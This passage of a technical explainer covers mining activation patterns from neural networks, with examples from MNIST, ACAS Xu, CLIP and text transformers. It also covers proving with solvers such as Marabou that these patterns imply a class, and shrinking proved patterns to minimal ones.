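An exception of this kind does not necessarily refute the rule that a solver would check. That rule concerns only the network's output, whereas the labels here also require the output to be correct. If the network classifies an image of a 7 as a 2, the image counts against the held-out precision but is consistent with the solver's rule.

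The rule for misclassified images loses the most on new data, with recall falling from 50% to 30% and precision from 100% to 80%. It also had by far the least data to learn from. Precision of 80% is still a strong result, because a rule that selected images at random would almost never select an error. The 54 training images are about half of the network's training errors, so the network misclassifies well under 1% of the 60,000 training images.

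All three are chosen examples. They show what the method can find, but the average quality of its rules may be lower.

### Counting states class by class

Geng and colleagues obtain their single pattern per class by counting. Take all training images of a class, and let sₖ be the share of them for which neuron k is on. For a chosen number δ above 0.5, the pattern for the class then contains

- "neuron k on" if sₖ ≥ δ,
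- "neuron k off" if sₖ ≤ 1 − δ, and
- no constraint on neuron k otherwise.

With δ = 0.99, for example, a neuron is on in the pattern if at least 99% of the images turn it on, and off if at most 1% do. The threshold δ must be greater than 0.5, because at δ = 0.5 a neuron that exactly half of the images turn on would be both on and off. Counting requires only the neuron states that the network already computes when it classifies the images.

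In the toy network, all three example inputs of class 1 turn a₁ and b₁ on and b₂ off, but only one turns a₂ on. With δ = 1, the mined pattern is {a₁ on, b₁ on, b₂ off}. This pattern guarantees class 1 because it includes {b₁ on, b₂ off}, which was proved by hand to do so. The constraint on a₁ is redundant because b₁ can be on only when a₁ is.

On the first hidden layer alone, counting with δ = 1 yields {a₁ on}, which is wider than the tree's {a₁ on, a₂ off} and includes an input of class 2. This happens because tree learning selects neurons whose states differ between classes, while counting uses only the states that members of one class have in common. Counting therefore depends on the number of constraints to exclude other classes. With hundreds of neurons to match, an image of another digit is likely to violate at least one constraint.

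### A lower δ gives a tighter pattern

Geng and colleagues call δ a relaxing factor and the result a δ-relaxed pattern, and they describe lowering δ from 1.0 to 0.99 as slightly relaxing the pattern. But a lower δ makes the pattern harder for an input to follow, because it relaxes the test that a neuron has to pass to enter the pattern. At δ = 1, a neuron enters only if it has the same state for every image of the class. At δ = 0.9, the same state for 90% of the images is enough, so more neurons enter and an input has more constraints to satisfy.

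The toy network shows this too. If δ drops from 1 to 0.6, neuron a₂ qualifies as off, because only a third of the class turns it on. The pattern then constrains all four neurons, and (1, 0) no longer follows it. Just above δ = 0.5, the method constrains nearly every neuron to the state that most images of the class give it, and there may be no image that produces that exact combination of states.

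The method's widest pattern is therefore the one for δ = 1, and it can be too wide to be useful. Geng and colleagues say that no pattern exists for CIFAR10 at δ = 1.0, presumably because no neuron has the same state for every photograph of a class. They used 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 instead.

### A share per neuron is not a share per pattern

Setting δ = 0.9 in the counting method does not guarantee that 90% of the class follows the whole pattern, because the method applies δ to each neuron separately. Geng and colleagues' formal definition does require at least a share δ of the class to follow the whole pattern, but they note that the counting method is only an approximate way of finding such patterns.

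Their own small example is enough to show the gap. It is a network with six neurons, and ten of its training points belong to the class "red". The ten points have three different signatures:

| Points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |
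| Share on | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

At δ = 0.8, all six neurons qualify. Neuron 1 is on for exactly 80% of the points, and neuron 6 is on for only 10%, which is below the 20% limit. The mined pattern is the signature in the first row. Only 7 of the 10 points follow it, even though each neuron's constraint holds for at least 8, because two points violate the constraint on neuron 1 and a different point violates the one on neuron 6.

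As a pattern constrains more neurons, the share of a class that follows the whole pattern can fall far below the share that meets each constraint. Suppose that a pattern constrains m neurons and that each constraint holds for a share δ of the class. If the same images fail every constraint, a share δ follows the pattern. If the failures are independent, the share is δᵐ, which for δ = 0.99 is 37% with 100 neurons and less than 1% with 500. If no image fails more than one constraint, the share is 1 − m(1 − δ), which for the same δ reaches zero at 100 neurons.

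Real patterns match more images than they would if neurons failed independently, because many neurons are far more consistent than δ requires and an unusual image tends to violate many constraints at once. Even so, at δ = 0.90, only 111 of the 980 zeros in the MNIST test set follow the pattern for zero (11% rather than 90%). About 21 independent neurons, each failing for exactly 10% of the images, would produce the same loss, and the smaller of the two MNIST networks has 1,024 neurons. So δ is best treated as a setting of the mining method, and the pattern's recall has to be measured separately by counting the images that follow all of it.

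### Rules for a vision-language model

The networks discussed so far have at most a few thousand neurons. In 2025 Gopinath and colleagues tried tree mining on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a caption. Given one caption per class, CLIP can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits best, without being trained for that task. It correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 images of cars and trucks. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that distinguish its correct answers from its errors, using 97 misclassified images and 400 correctly classified ones.

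CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models. The experiment used the output of a normalisation step in the encoder's 18th processing block, which has 1,024 values at each of 257 positions, or 263,168 values per image. These values do not come from ReLU neurons, so the decision tree used thresholds. Recording the values took 262 seconds and extracting the rules took 81 seconds, so mining was fast even on this large model.

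The rules themselves do not hold up. The published rule for correct answers has six thresholds. It covers 277 training images, which is 92.33% of the correct ones, so the training set had 300 correct images. The rule for errors has three thresholds and covers 21 training images, or 43.75% of the errors, which makes 48 errors. This leaves 100 correct images and 49 errors for testing, and the reported test results match these numbers exactly:

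| Rule | Test images that follow it | Of these, as predicted | Precision | Share of such images in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is correct | 103 | 69 | 66.99% | 67.11% |
| CLIP is wrong | 11 | 4 | 36.36% | 32.89% |

The precision of the "correct" rule equals the base rate, the share of correct images in the test set. The pattern fits 69 of the 100 correct images and 34 of the 49 errors, or 69% of each group, so whether an image fits the pattern doesn't help predict whether CLIP is right. The "wrong" rule finds 4 errors among 11 images, and 11 random images would contain between 3 and 4 on average.

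In a second experiment they gave the tree four labels, separating cars from trucks as well as correct from incorrect answers. The rule for correctly classified cars has a precision of 59% on the test images, of which such cars make up 34%. A rule that only recognised cars would reach 70%, because 50 of the 71 cars in the test set are correctly classified. The rule for correctly classified trucks also has a precision of 59%, while a perfect truck detector would reach 64%. The two rules for errors identified 1 of 21 misclassified cars and 3 of 28 misclassified trucks. The trees evidently found values that distinguish cars from trucks, but there is no sign in the test figures that they also found values that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

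Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the first pair of rules shows potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour. The held-out results do not support this. A likely reason is that there were only 348 training images, with 263,168 values for each. A tree then has up to 91 million possible first splits, and some of them will separate the training labels well by chance. The ACAS Xu trees, by contrast, used only 50 neurons and hundreds of thousands of inputs. The experiment leaves open whether CLIP's errors have a recognisable pattern of activations, since 48 training errors are too few to find one among so many values.

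### Rules inside language models

Other groups have since mined related rules from transformers that process text. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds logical rules from conditions on the hidden values of any chosen layer, and tests the method on a transformer that judges the sentiment of a text. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models fine-tuned as classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm.

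Gao and colleagues use vocabulary words rather than single neurons as their on/off variables. They translate the model's internal state at each word of the text into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The variable "amazing" is on if "amazing" is among the top-scoring words at any position in the text, even if the text doesn't contain it. They then count how often each variable is on for each of the classifier's two possible answers, and keep the variables with the largest difference. They use these variables to fit either a short logical formula or a scorecard, which adds up the weights of the variables that are on.

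On held-out texts from six two-class tasks, a one-variable rule agreed with the classifier 76.7% of the time on average, and a 16-variable scorecard 88.8%. Always guessing the more common answer would give between 50.0% and 57.2%, depending on the task. Unlike the CLIP rules, both methods clearly beat the base rate.

It is less clear whether the rules describe this particular classifier or just the task. On the 281 held-out texts where the classifier was wrong, the rules gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time. When Gao and colleagues fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's answers, overall agreement was almost unchanged at 88.7%, and the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. The weights therefore seem to contain little specific to the classifier's mistakes, although the choice of variables still depended on its answers.

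Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, looked for small sets of neurons that are sufficient for the next word produced by the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they ranked neurons by their contribution to that word and added them to a rule one at a time, keeping a neuron only if it made the output more stable when the prompt changed. They stopped once the rule's precision, the share of altered prompts for which the output stayed the same, reached at least 90%, and then removed any unnecessary neurons. On a sentiment dataset, the final rules contained 1.53 neurons on average and had a precision of 91.92%. That precision is largely a result of the 90% stopping threshold.

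Yu and colleagues also use precision in a different sense. They fix the values of the chosen neurons while the model reads the altered prompts, and measure how often the output stays the same. An activation pattern instead describes the inputs that put the neurons into the required states without intervention. The method sets each neuron to 6.5 times the highest activation recorded for the prompt and its variants. None of those prompts would produce such a value on its own, so a pattern requiring these values would have a support of zero over the recorded inputs.

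## Proving that a pattern implies an output

A rule based on a mined pattern such as {a₂ off} can hold for every input in the data and still be false. To determine whether it is true, a solver has to search the whole region that the pattern describes, including the parts where the data has no inputs.

### The query

The solver looks for an input that follows the pattern σ but violates the postcondition P. For the postcondition "class c wins", the query has three parts:

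- **The network.** Each hidden neuron has two variables, its weighted sum z and its output v. A linear equation connects z to the outputs of the previous layer, and the constraint v = max(0, z) connects v to z.
- **The pattern.** Each neuron that is on in σ adds the constraint z > 0, and each neuron that is off adds z ≤ 0. A threshold pattern compares z with some other number instead of 0.
- **The violation.** Some other class d scores at least as high as c, so y_d ≥ y_c.

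Each competing class d gets a query of its own, as in the first section.

When work on activation patterns began, solvers were normally given conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore had to modify Reluplex in 2019 so that it could also constrain the neurons in between.

### Why a fixed neuron needs no case split

The constraint v = max(0, z) is the only nonlinear part of the query. It has two linear cases, z ≥ 0 with v = z and z ≤ 0 with v = 0. Linear programming can handle each case but not the choice between them, so each undecided neuron can double the solver's work.

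A pattern specifies in advance whether each of its neurons is on or off. When a neuron has to be on, Geng and colleagues replace its max constraint in Marabou with the two linear constraints v = z and z ≥ 0. Each neuron in the pattern therefore halves the maximum number of cases.

The saving is often greater, because fixing one neuron limits the values that reach later neurons. Duong and colleagues call a neuron stable if it has the same state for every input that the query allows. In their example, which has two inputs and four hidden neurons, the solver has to prove that the first score exceeds the second for all inputs in a given box. Linear bounds show that one neuron's weighted sum lies between 0 and 0.9, so that neuron is stable and three remain undecided. The solver then tries both states of one of these. If it is off, the first score exceeds the second by at least 0.0001, so this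 branch contains no counterexample. If it is on, the bounds still allow the first score to fall below the second by 0.0941, so the solver has to split again.

Each branch of this search is an activation pattern. The solver normally starts with every neuron free and adds constraints until the property follows, but a mined pattern supplies many of those constraints at the start.

### The toy network by hand

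With only two classes, the toy network needs one query per rule. Since y₁ = b₁ − b₂ and y₂ = b₂ − b₁, the violation y₂ ≥ y₁ simplifies to b₂ ≥ b₁. The query for the pattern {a₁ on} is then:

- a₁ = x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ > 0
- a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b₁ = max(0, 0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂)
- b₂ = max(0, −0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂)
- b₂ ≥ b₁

Three max constraints remain. Suppose the solver splits on a₂ and tries "off" first. Then a₂ and b₂ are 0, and b₁ is 0.5a₁, which is positive. This contradicts b₂ ≥ b₁, so the branch has no solution.

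In the other branch, a₂ equals x₁ + x₂. If the solver tries b₁ off and b₂ on, the remaining conditions are x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 0, 0.3x₁ ≤ 0.7x₂ and 0.4x₁ < 0.6x₂. The input (4, 3), the counterexample from the first section, meets all of them, so the solver returns SAT.

Adding "a₂ off" to the pattern removes the branch that contained the counterexample. The remaining branch has no solution, so the query returns UNSAT, which proves the rule for {a₁ on, a₂ off}. The proof requires no splitting because the two fixed neurons already force b₁ on and b₂ off.

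A layer pattern can have a short proof even though it leaves every neuron in earlier layers unconstrained. For example, the layer pattern {b₁ on, b₂ off} directly contradicts b₂ ≥ b₁.

A neuron with z = 0 is off by definition, but Geng and colleagues' encoding requires only z ≥ 0 for a neuron that is on. In the toy network, this relaxed version of {a₁ on, a₂ off} admits the input (−1, −1), where the weighted sum of a₁ is 0 and the scores tie. The solver would report this input as a counterexample even though it doesn't follow the pattern. The *Prophecy* tool's queries ignore ties, so they avoid this false counterexample.

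### Repair after a counterexample

A counterexample doesn't have to end the search for a valid rule. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues tightened a failed layer pattern in up to two steps:

1. Find the neurons in the layer that have the same state for all supporting inputs, add them to the pattern, and query the solver again.
2. If that fails, choose one supporting input, constrain every neuron in the layer to its state for that input, and query the solver once more.

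If the second step fails too, they discard the pattern.

The first step alone repairs {a₂ off}. The pattern's two supporting inputs, (0, −1) and (1, −1), both turn a₁ on, so the step produces {a₁ on, a₂ off}, and the solver can prove that this new pattern implies the output. Because the step adds only states that all the supporting inputs share, it keeps all of those inputs and removes only parts of the region where the data contained no examples.

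The second step can shrink the region drastically and still fail to produce a pattern that implies the output. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both turn on a₁ and a₂ but belong to different classes. Starting from (1, 0), the step would produce {a₁ on, a₂ on}, which doesn't imply class 1.

Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding each counterexample to the dataset and fitting a new tree. The new tree would avoid the known counterexamples, but they warn that this may take too many solver calls.

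Counterexamples can also be informative. Some of the failed MNIST proofs produced images that Gopinath and colleagues regard as potential adversarial examples, because the images share a pattern with ordinary images but get a different label. The query doesn't require a counterexample to look like a digit, so some can be garbage images. Geng and colleagues treat a garbage image as a reason to refine the pattern, and a counterexample that looks like a real digit as evidence of a weakness in the network.

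### Proof times for aircraft advisories

On the ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues tried to prove that their fifth-layer pattern implies the output "clear of conflict". They succeeded within 5 minutes, after two refinement steps strengthened the pattern to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

The paper doesn't report how many inputs follow the strengthened pattern. If the 48 neurons are those that all supporting inputs share, the support is still 109,417. If they come from a single input, the support could be far smaller. The first reading fits the 48 better, because the single-input step fixes all 50 neurons, but the paper mentions two steps, which suggests the second. The claim that a proved rule covers more than a quarter of the dataset depends on which reading is right.

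The 3,600 closed patterns derived from the same layer pattern took about 1 minute each to prove. A closed pattern also fixes the 200 neurons in the first four layers, so only the sixth layer and the free neurons of the fifth can remain undecided. All 3,600 proofs take about 60 hours if run one after another, and the patterns together cover only 5% of the original pattern's support. Some other closed patterns with high support remained unproved after 12 hours, so fixing many neurons doesn't guarantee a fast proof.

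The fifth-layer rule also served as a stepping stone in proofs of other ACAS Xu properties.

### Proofs within the range of the data

*Prophecy* runs its proofs with Marabou. For a given class, it selects the rule with the highest training support. It then computes the smallest and largest value of every input coordinate over the supporting inputs, and does the same for every neuron in the rule's layer. The proof proceeds in up to three rounds:

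1. The inputs and the layer's values may vary within these ranges.
2. The inputs may still vary, but the layer's values must equal those of one supporting input.
3. The input itself must equal that supporting input.

In each round, the tool runs one query for every class it has not yet excluded. If some queries find a counterexample or time out, the tool moves on to the next round with the remaining classes.

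A proof in the first round therefore covers only part of the pattern's region. On the toy network, the pattern {a₁ on, a₂ off} describes a quarter of the plane, but its supporting inputs are (0, −1) and (1, −1). These inputs give a range of 0 to 1 for x₁ and exactly −1 for x₂, so the first round would prove the rule only for the line segment between them. For images, if a pixel is black in every supporting image, the proof covers only images where that pixel is completely black. A new image with a faint grey value there can follow the pattern and still lie outside the proof.

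The later rounds prove much less. Once every value in a layer is fixed, the layers after it compute the same scores, so the result of the second round is known in advance. The third round amounts to running the network on one training image. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the last round always returns UNSAT, which guarantees that the procedure ends. The procedure can therefore also end in success for a false rule, so a user has to check in which round the tool excluded each class.

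Proof times differed widely between two of the MNIST rules from the previous section. The solver proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds, in the first round. That rule already comes close to requiring a high score for 5, and only digit 9 has an upper limit (2,664) above the lower limit for digit 5, so the solver probably had little left to prove.

The rule for 2, which uses the previous layer, was much harder to prove. In the first round, the solver excluded digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

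The tool's published pseudocode reverses the inequality between the scores. This is presumably a misprint, because as written, every supporting image would count as a counterexample.

The tool can also handle networks that predict a number instead of a class, but they need a different postcondition. For the model of aircraft wing noise, Gopinath and colleagues had mined rules for estimates within 0.192 of the true value. A solver can't check this for untested inputs, because their true values are unknown. They therefore formulated a weaker postcondition, which requires the output to stay between the smallest and largest outputs for the supporting inputs, with a margin of 0.192 at each end. A very inaccurate estimate can still satisfy this if it falls within that range.

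### Three checks on a class pattern

Geng and colleagues mined one pattern per class, which let them ask questions about entire classes. They defined three properties for a solver to check:

- **NAP robustness.** Every input that follows the pattern for class i gets its highest score for class i. This is the rule from the earlier sections, with no other limit on the input.
- **NAP-augmented robustness.** The same holds for every input that follows the pattern and also lies in an L∞ ball around a reference input.
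- **Non-ambiguity.** No input follows the patterns of two different classes.

The second property is weaker than the first because it concerns only part of the pattern's region. It is useful when the first is false or too hard to prove, and it can hold for much larger balls than robustness can without a pattern.

Non-ambiguity doesn't involve the network's output. If two patterns both pass the first check, they are also non-ambiguous, because an input can't have its highest score for two classes. The converse isn't true, because two patterns can be disjoint and still contain misclassified inputs. Geng and colleagues describe non-ambiguity as a sanity check.

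### Digit 1 over the whole input space

Geng and colleagues' main proof concerns the digit 1. They started from the training image of a 1 mentioned in the first section, which has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2. For each of the other nine digits, they used Marabou to check whether the network could assign that digit to an input in the given region.

| Region | Digits excluded | Counterexample found | Timed out |
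|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | None | 0, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Same ball, with the pattern for δ = 1 | 3, 6 | 0, 2, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Same ball, with the pattern for δ = 0.99 | All nine | None | None |
| Ball of radius 1, with the pattern for δ = 0.99 | All nine | None | None |

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. The last row is therefore a proof that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of ones, 959 follow it.

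The table also shows that patterns speed up the search. Without a pattern, Marabou reached the 10-minute limit on six of the nine queries. With the wide pattern for δ = 1, it proved two of these six and found a counterexample to a third. With the tighter pattern for δ = 0.99, it finished all nine within the limit.

Geng and colleagues report a whole-space proof only for the digit 1, which is probably one of the easiest cases. In their measurements, images of ones resemble each other much more closely than images of any other digit do. The proof shows that a solver can handle a pattern for a whole class of images, but the same might not work for an 8.

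### Overlap between class patterns

The ten digit patterns form 45 pairs. Some pairs need no solver, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. For the other pairs, Marabou searches for an input that follows both patterns.

At δ = 1, the check failed for every pair of digits, because Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input follows both patterns for any pair, partly through conflicting neurons and partly with Marabou.

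The difference comes from the number of constraints. At δ = 1, each digit's pattern shares between 93% and 98% of its neurons with the pattern that overlaps it most. At δ = 0.99, where the patterns have more constraints, this overlap falls to between 83% and 91%. The extra constraints make it harder for one input to follow two patterns.

The boundary problem from the toy network also affects this check. Geng and colleagues illustrate their encoding with a small network whose two inputs, x₀ and x₁, are each between 0 and 0.3. The pattern for one class requires a neuron with weighted sum 0.1x₀ − 0.6x₁ to be on, so x₀ must be more than six times x₁. The pattern for the other class requires a neuron with weighted sum 4.2x₀ − 4.2x₁ to be off, so x₀ must be at most x₁. No input in this range can meet both conditions. But the published constraints require the first neuron's weighted sum only to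 be at least 0, so the input (0, 0) satisfies them and a solver would report an overlap that doesn't exist.

### Estimates where proofs are infeasible

For larger networks, the fallback is the probabilistic statement from the first section, which Gopinath and colleagues write as

E[P(F(X)) | σ(X)] ≥ τ.

In practice, the pattern's precision on held-out data serves as the estimate of the left-hand side.

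Even a perfect result on held-out data leaves uncertainty. If n independent held-out inputs follow a pattern and all satisfy the postcondition, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true failure rate is roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 inputs. With ten inputs, the limit is 26%. This is a serious problem for narrow patterns, such as the many ACAS Xu patterns that cover fewer than ten inputs.

The estimate also applies only to inputs like those in the dataset. An attacker can search for exceptions instead of choosing inputs at random, so high precision gives little protection, while a proof covers the attacker's inputs too.

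Gopinath and colleagues tested patterns empirically, without attempting a proof, on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, one of which had 4,608 neurons. They kept the patterns whose precision on 5,000 validation images exceeded a chosen threshold. In 2024, Geng and colleagues used sampling to estimate the smallest sufficient patterns, and said that formally verifying the results was impractical with their solver.

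### Which networks current verifiers attempt

The annual verification competition shows what kinds of networks solvers are now expected to handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Some of the 2026 benchmarks are shown below, with the average time limit calculated from each benchmark's total budget.

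| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 30 seconds |
| ViT (image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1.7 minutes |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 1.7 minutes |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 1.7 minutes |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

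Verifiers attempt networks as large as those on this list, but they may not solve every query. The larger of the two MNIST networks in Geng and colleagues' 2023 experiments has about 530,000 parameters, which is small by current standards.

The parameter count is also a poor guide to whether a pattern proof is feasible, because the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs can change state within the queried region. In a tiny ball around one image, most neurons may be stable, so even a very large network can behave almost like a linear function. In a proof over the whole input space, every pixel can vary across its full range, so far more of the neurons outside the pattern could be either active or inactive. A verifier that can handle small balls on VGGNet16 therefore can't necessarily prove a pattern over that network's whole input space.

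The pattern studies haven't used the strongest current tools. Both groups used Marabou, which is not among the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Each split on a ReLU fixes it as on in one case and off in the other, so the tool already handles such constraints internally, though users may not be able to supply their own.

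### Constraints on hidden neurons

Marabou lets a user set bounds on hidden neurons through its programming interface, and *Prophecy* relies on this. Most competition tools instead read queries in a shared file format, VNN-LIB. Its first version could constrain only a network's inputs and outputs, so it could not express an activation pattern.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that removes this restriction. A query can now name the values at a hidden point of the network and constrain them. In one example, a network for 28 × 28 images has a hidden layer of 128 values, and the query requires the first to be at least 0.5. To state an on/off pattern, a user would name a layer's weighted sums and add one comparison with 0 for each constrained neuron. The format also allows "or", so one query can cover all the competing classes.

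Tools still only partly support the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the 2026 benchmarks in version 2.0 and fell back on version 1.0 when a benchmark used a construct they didn't support. This fallback can't work for a pattern, because version 1.0 can't express constraints on hidden neurons. Every benchmark in the competition's main track also exists in version 1.0, so a verifier could do well there without supporting these constraints.

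### Rounding errors

Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. Roy and colleagues point out that a proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the deployed one. For this reason, Version 2.0 lets users state explicitly in a query that reasoning with real numbers is acceptable.

Rounding can switch a neuron's state if its exact weighted sum is very close to 0. A computer may then report that an input follows a pattern proved to imply an output when, in exact arithmetic, the input lies just outside the pattern's region, where the proof doesn't apply.

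## Removing neurons that a proof does not need

Adding a constraint to the pattern of a proved rule keeps the rule true but can shrink the region it covers. Removing a constraint can make the rule false, but often the rule stays true and can cover more inputs. In the toy network, {b₁ on} implies class 1 over 158 degrees, while the full signature of (1, −1), which includes that constraint, covers only 90 degrees.

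Patterns mined by counting can also include neurons that a proof does not need. In 2023, Geng and colleagues constrained every neuron whose state was consistent enough within a class.

### Minimal and minimum patterns

A valid pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its neurons makes the rule false. It is minimum if no valid pattern constrains fewer neurons. In the toy network, {a₁ on, a₂ off} is minimal for class 1, since neither constraint is enough on its own. But it isn't minimum, because {b₁ on} is also valid and constrains only one neuron.

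Testing whether a pattern is minimal takes one solver query per neuron. Queries that free several neurons together are unnecessary, because if freeing one of them lets in a counterexample, freeing more can't remove it. Finding a minimum pattern is far harder. Gopinath and colleagues point out that it would require checking a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Geng and colleagues mined a pattern for the digit 0 with 751 constraints, which has about 10²²⁶ sub-patterns. Both groups therefore look for minimal patterns.

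Even a minimum pattern may not describe the largest region. Suppose the postcondition only requires class 1 to win or tie. Then {b₁ on}, {a₂ off} and {b₂ off} are all valid single-neuron patterns, but they cover 158, 180 and 259 degrees respectively.

### Relaxing the signature of one input

The 2019 algorithm starts from one input X whose output satisfies the postcondition, and looks for a closed pattern that X follows:

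1. Take the signature of X and ask the solver whether it implies the postcondition. If it doesn't, add the postcondition to the signature as an extra condition, as in the second section, and stop.
2. Free all neurons in the last hidden layer and query the solver again. If the rule still holds, free the layer before it, and continue towards the input.
3. When the rule fails, restore the layer that was just freed. Gopinath and colleagues call this the critical layer.
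4. Free the neurons of the critical layer one at a time. Keep each one free if the rule still holds, and restore it otherwise.

For the toy network, the input (1, −1) and the postcondition "class 1 wins", this takes five queries:

| Query | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ on, a₂ off, b₁ on, b₂ off | Proved |
| 2 | a₁ on, a₂ off | Proved |
| 3 | No constraints | False, for example at (0, 1) |
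| 4 | a₂ off | False, for example at (−1, 0) |
| 5 | a₁ on | False, for example at (4, 3) |

The third query identifies the first hidden layer as critical. The last two queries show that neither of its neurons can be freed, so the algorithm returns {a₁ on, a₂ off}.

Gopinath and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most n + m solver calls, where n is the number of layers, including the input and output, and m is the number of neurons in the widest layer. The limit is six calls for the toy network and 58 for the ACAS Xu network. Testing each of the ACAS Xu network's 300 neurons separately would take 300 calls.

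The algorithm avoids these calls by never freeing individual neurons in the layers before the critical one. Those layers stay fully constrained, which also keeps the pattern closed and its region convex. The result is minimal among closed patterns, but a pattern that isn't closed might need fewer neurons.

Gopinath and colleagues ran the algorithm on their small MNIST network and listed 22 patterns. The most successful one, for the digit 6, constrains 11 neurons and has a support of 3,904 images. At the other extreme, a pattern for the digit 9 still constrains all 100 neurons and has a support of 1 image. Ten of the 22 patterns have a support of 12 or less.

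The number of constraints in a pattern is a poor predictor of its support here. One pattern for the digit 2 constrains the same 11 neurons as the pattern for 6, but in different states, and only four images follow it. Support depends heavily on the starting image, because the algorithm can reach only patterns that are part of that image's signature.

### Whether the order of removal matters

Gopinath and colleagues write that the order within the critical layer doesn't matter, because the conditions in a layer are independent. Every order leads to a minimal pattern and takes the same number of calls, but different orders can lead to different patterns.

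In the toy network, the order in which the algorithm tries to free neurons changes the size of the final region. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the postcondition is that class 1 doesn't lose. The signature is {a₁ on, a₂ on, b₁ on, b₂ off}. Freeing the second hidden layer lets in (4, 3), where class 2 wins, so this layer is critical. Either of its two constraints is enough to exclude such inputs. If the algorithm tries b₁ first, it frees b₁ and has to keep "b₂ off", and the final region spans 79 degrees. If it tries b₂ first, it frees b₂ and has to keep "b₁ on", and the region spans only 68 degrees.

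The order of the layers matters even more. If an algorithm started again from (1, −1) with the postcondition "class 1 wins" and freed the first hidden layer before the second, it would keep {b₁ on, b₂ off} and then drop b₂. It would end with {b₁ on} and 158 degrees instead of {a₁ on, a₂ off} and 90 degrees. The 2019 algorithm can't do this, because {b₁ on} isn't closed.

### One solver call per neuron

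*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (preprint 2024, conference proceedings 2025) drops the requirement that patterns be closed. Geng and colleagues start from the mined pattern for a whole class and present three ways to shrink it. The most thorough, COARSEN, first runs the solver on the starting pattern and stops if the proof fails. Otherwise, it removes the constraint on each neuron in turn, restoring it if the solver can no longer prove the rule.

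A single pass is enough to find a minimal pattern. If freeing a neuron early in the pass admits a counterexample, freeing it at the end would admit the same one, because the pattern only gets wider during the pass. Which minimal pattern the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tries the neurons, as in the toy network.

This guarantee assumes that the solver always reaches an answer. Geng and colleagues gave Marabou five minutes per query and kept the neuron if time ran out. The final pattern is still proved, but it may contain neurons that a longer search would have freed. Each freed neuron is also one more whose state the solver may have to split on, so queries may get harder as the pass goes on. Neurons tested late could then stay in the pattern only because of the time limit.

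They tested the method on two networks. One has four layers of 32 neurons and sorts cases from a breast cancer dataset into two classes. The other is the smaller of the two MNIST networks from the 2023 work. The table lists the number of neurons in each pattern, with the number of solver calls in brackets. It also includes the two faster methods described in the next two parts of this section.

| Network and class | Starting pattern | Exhaustive | Sampling | Optimistic |
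|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | 102 | 31 (102) | 42 (47) | 61 (1) |
| Breast cancer, class 1 | 93 | 32 (93) | 45 (41) | 54 (3) |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 751 | 480 (751) | 532 (33) | 618 (15) |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 745 | 491 (745) | 559 (27) | 630 (18) |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 712 | 506 (712) | 562 (25) | 699 (21) |

The exhaustive method keeps about a third of the constraints for the breast cancer network and between 64% and 71% for MNIST. The constraints it keeps correspond to about a quarter of all neurons in the breast cancer network and just under half for MNIST.

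The wider patterns cover more of the test data, and by Geng and colleagues' estimates their regions are also larger by several orders of magnitude. Recall on the test data rises as follows:

| Network and class | Starting pattern | Exhaustive | Sampling | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | 81.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Breast cancer, class 1 | 80.3% | 94.4% | 91.5% | 87.3% |
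| MNIST, digit 0 | 71.5% | 98.8% | 93.0% | 81.3% |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 70.1% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 75.2% | 97.5% | 93.6% | 84.1% |

For the digit 0, the exhaustive pattern covers about as many test images as the 2023 pattern that also matched 20 images of other digits. Geng and colleagues report the exhaustive pattern as proved, so an image of another digit can match it only if the network misclassifies that image as a 0.

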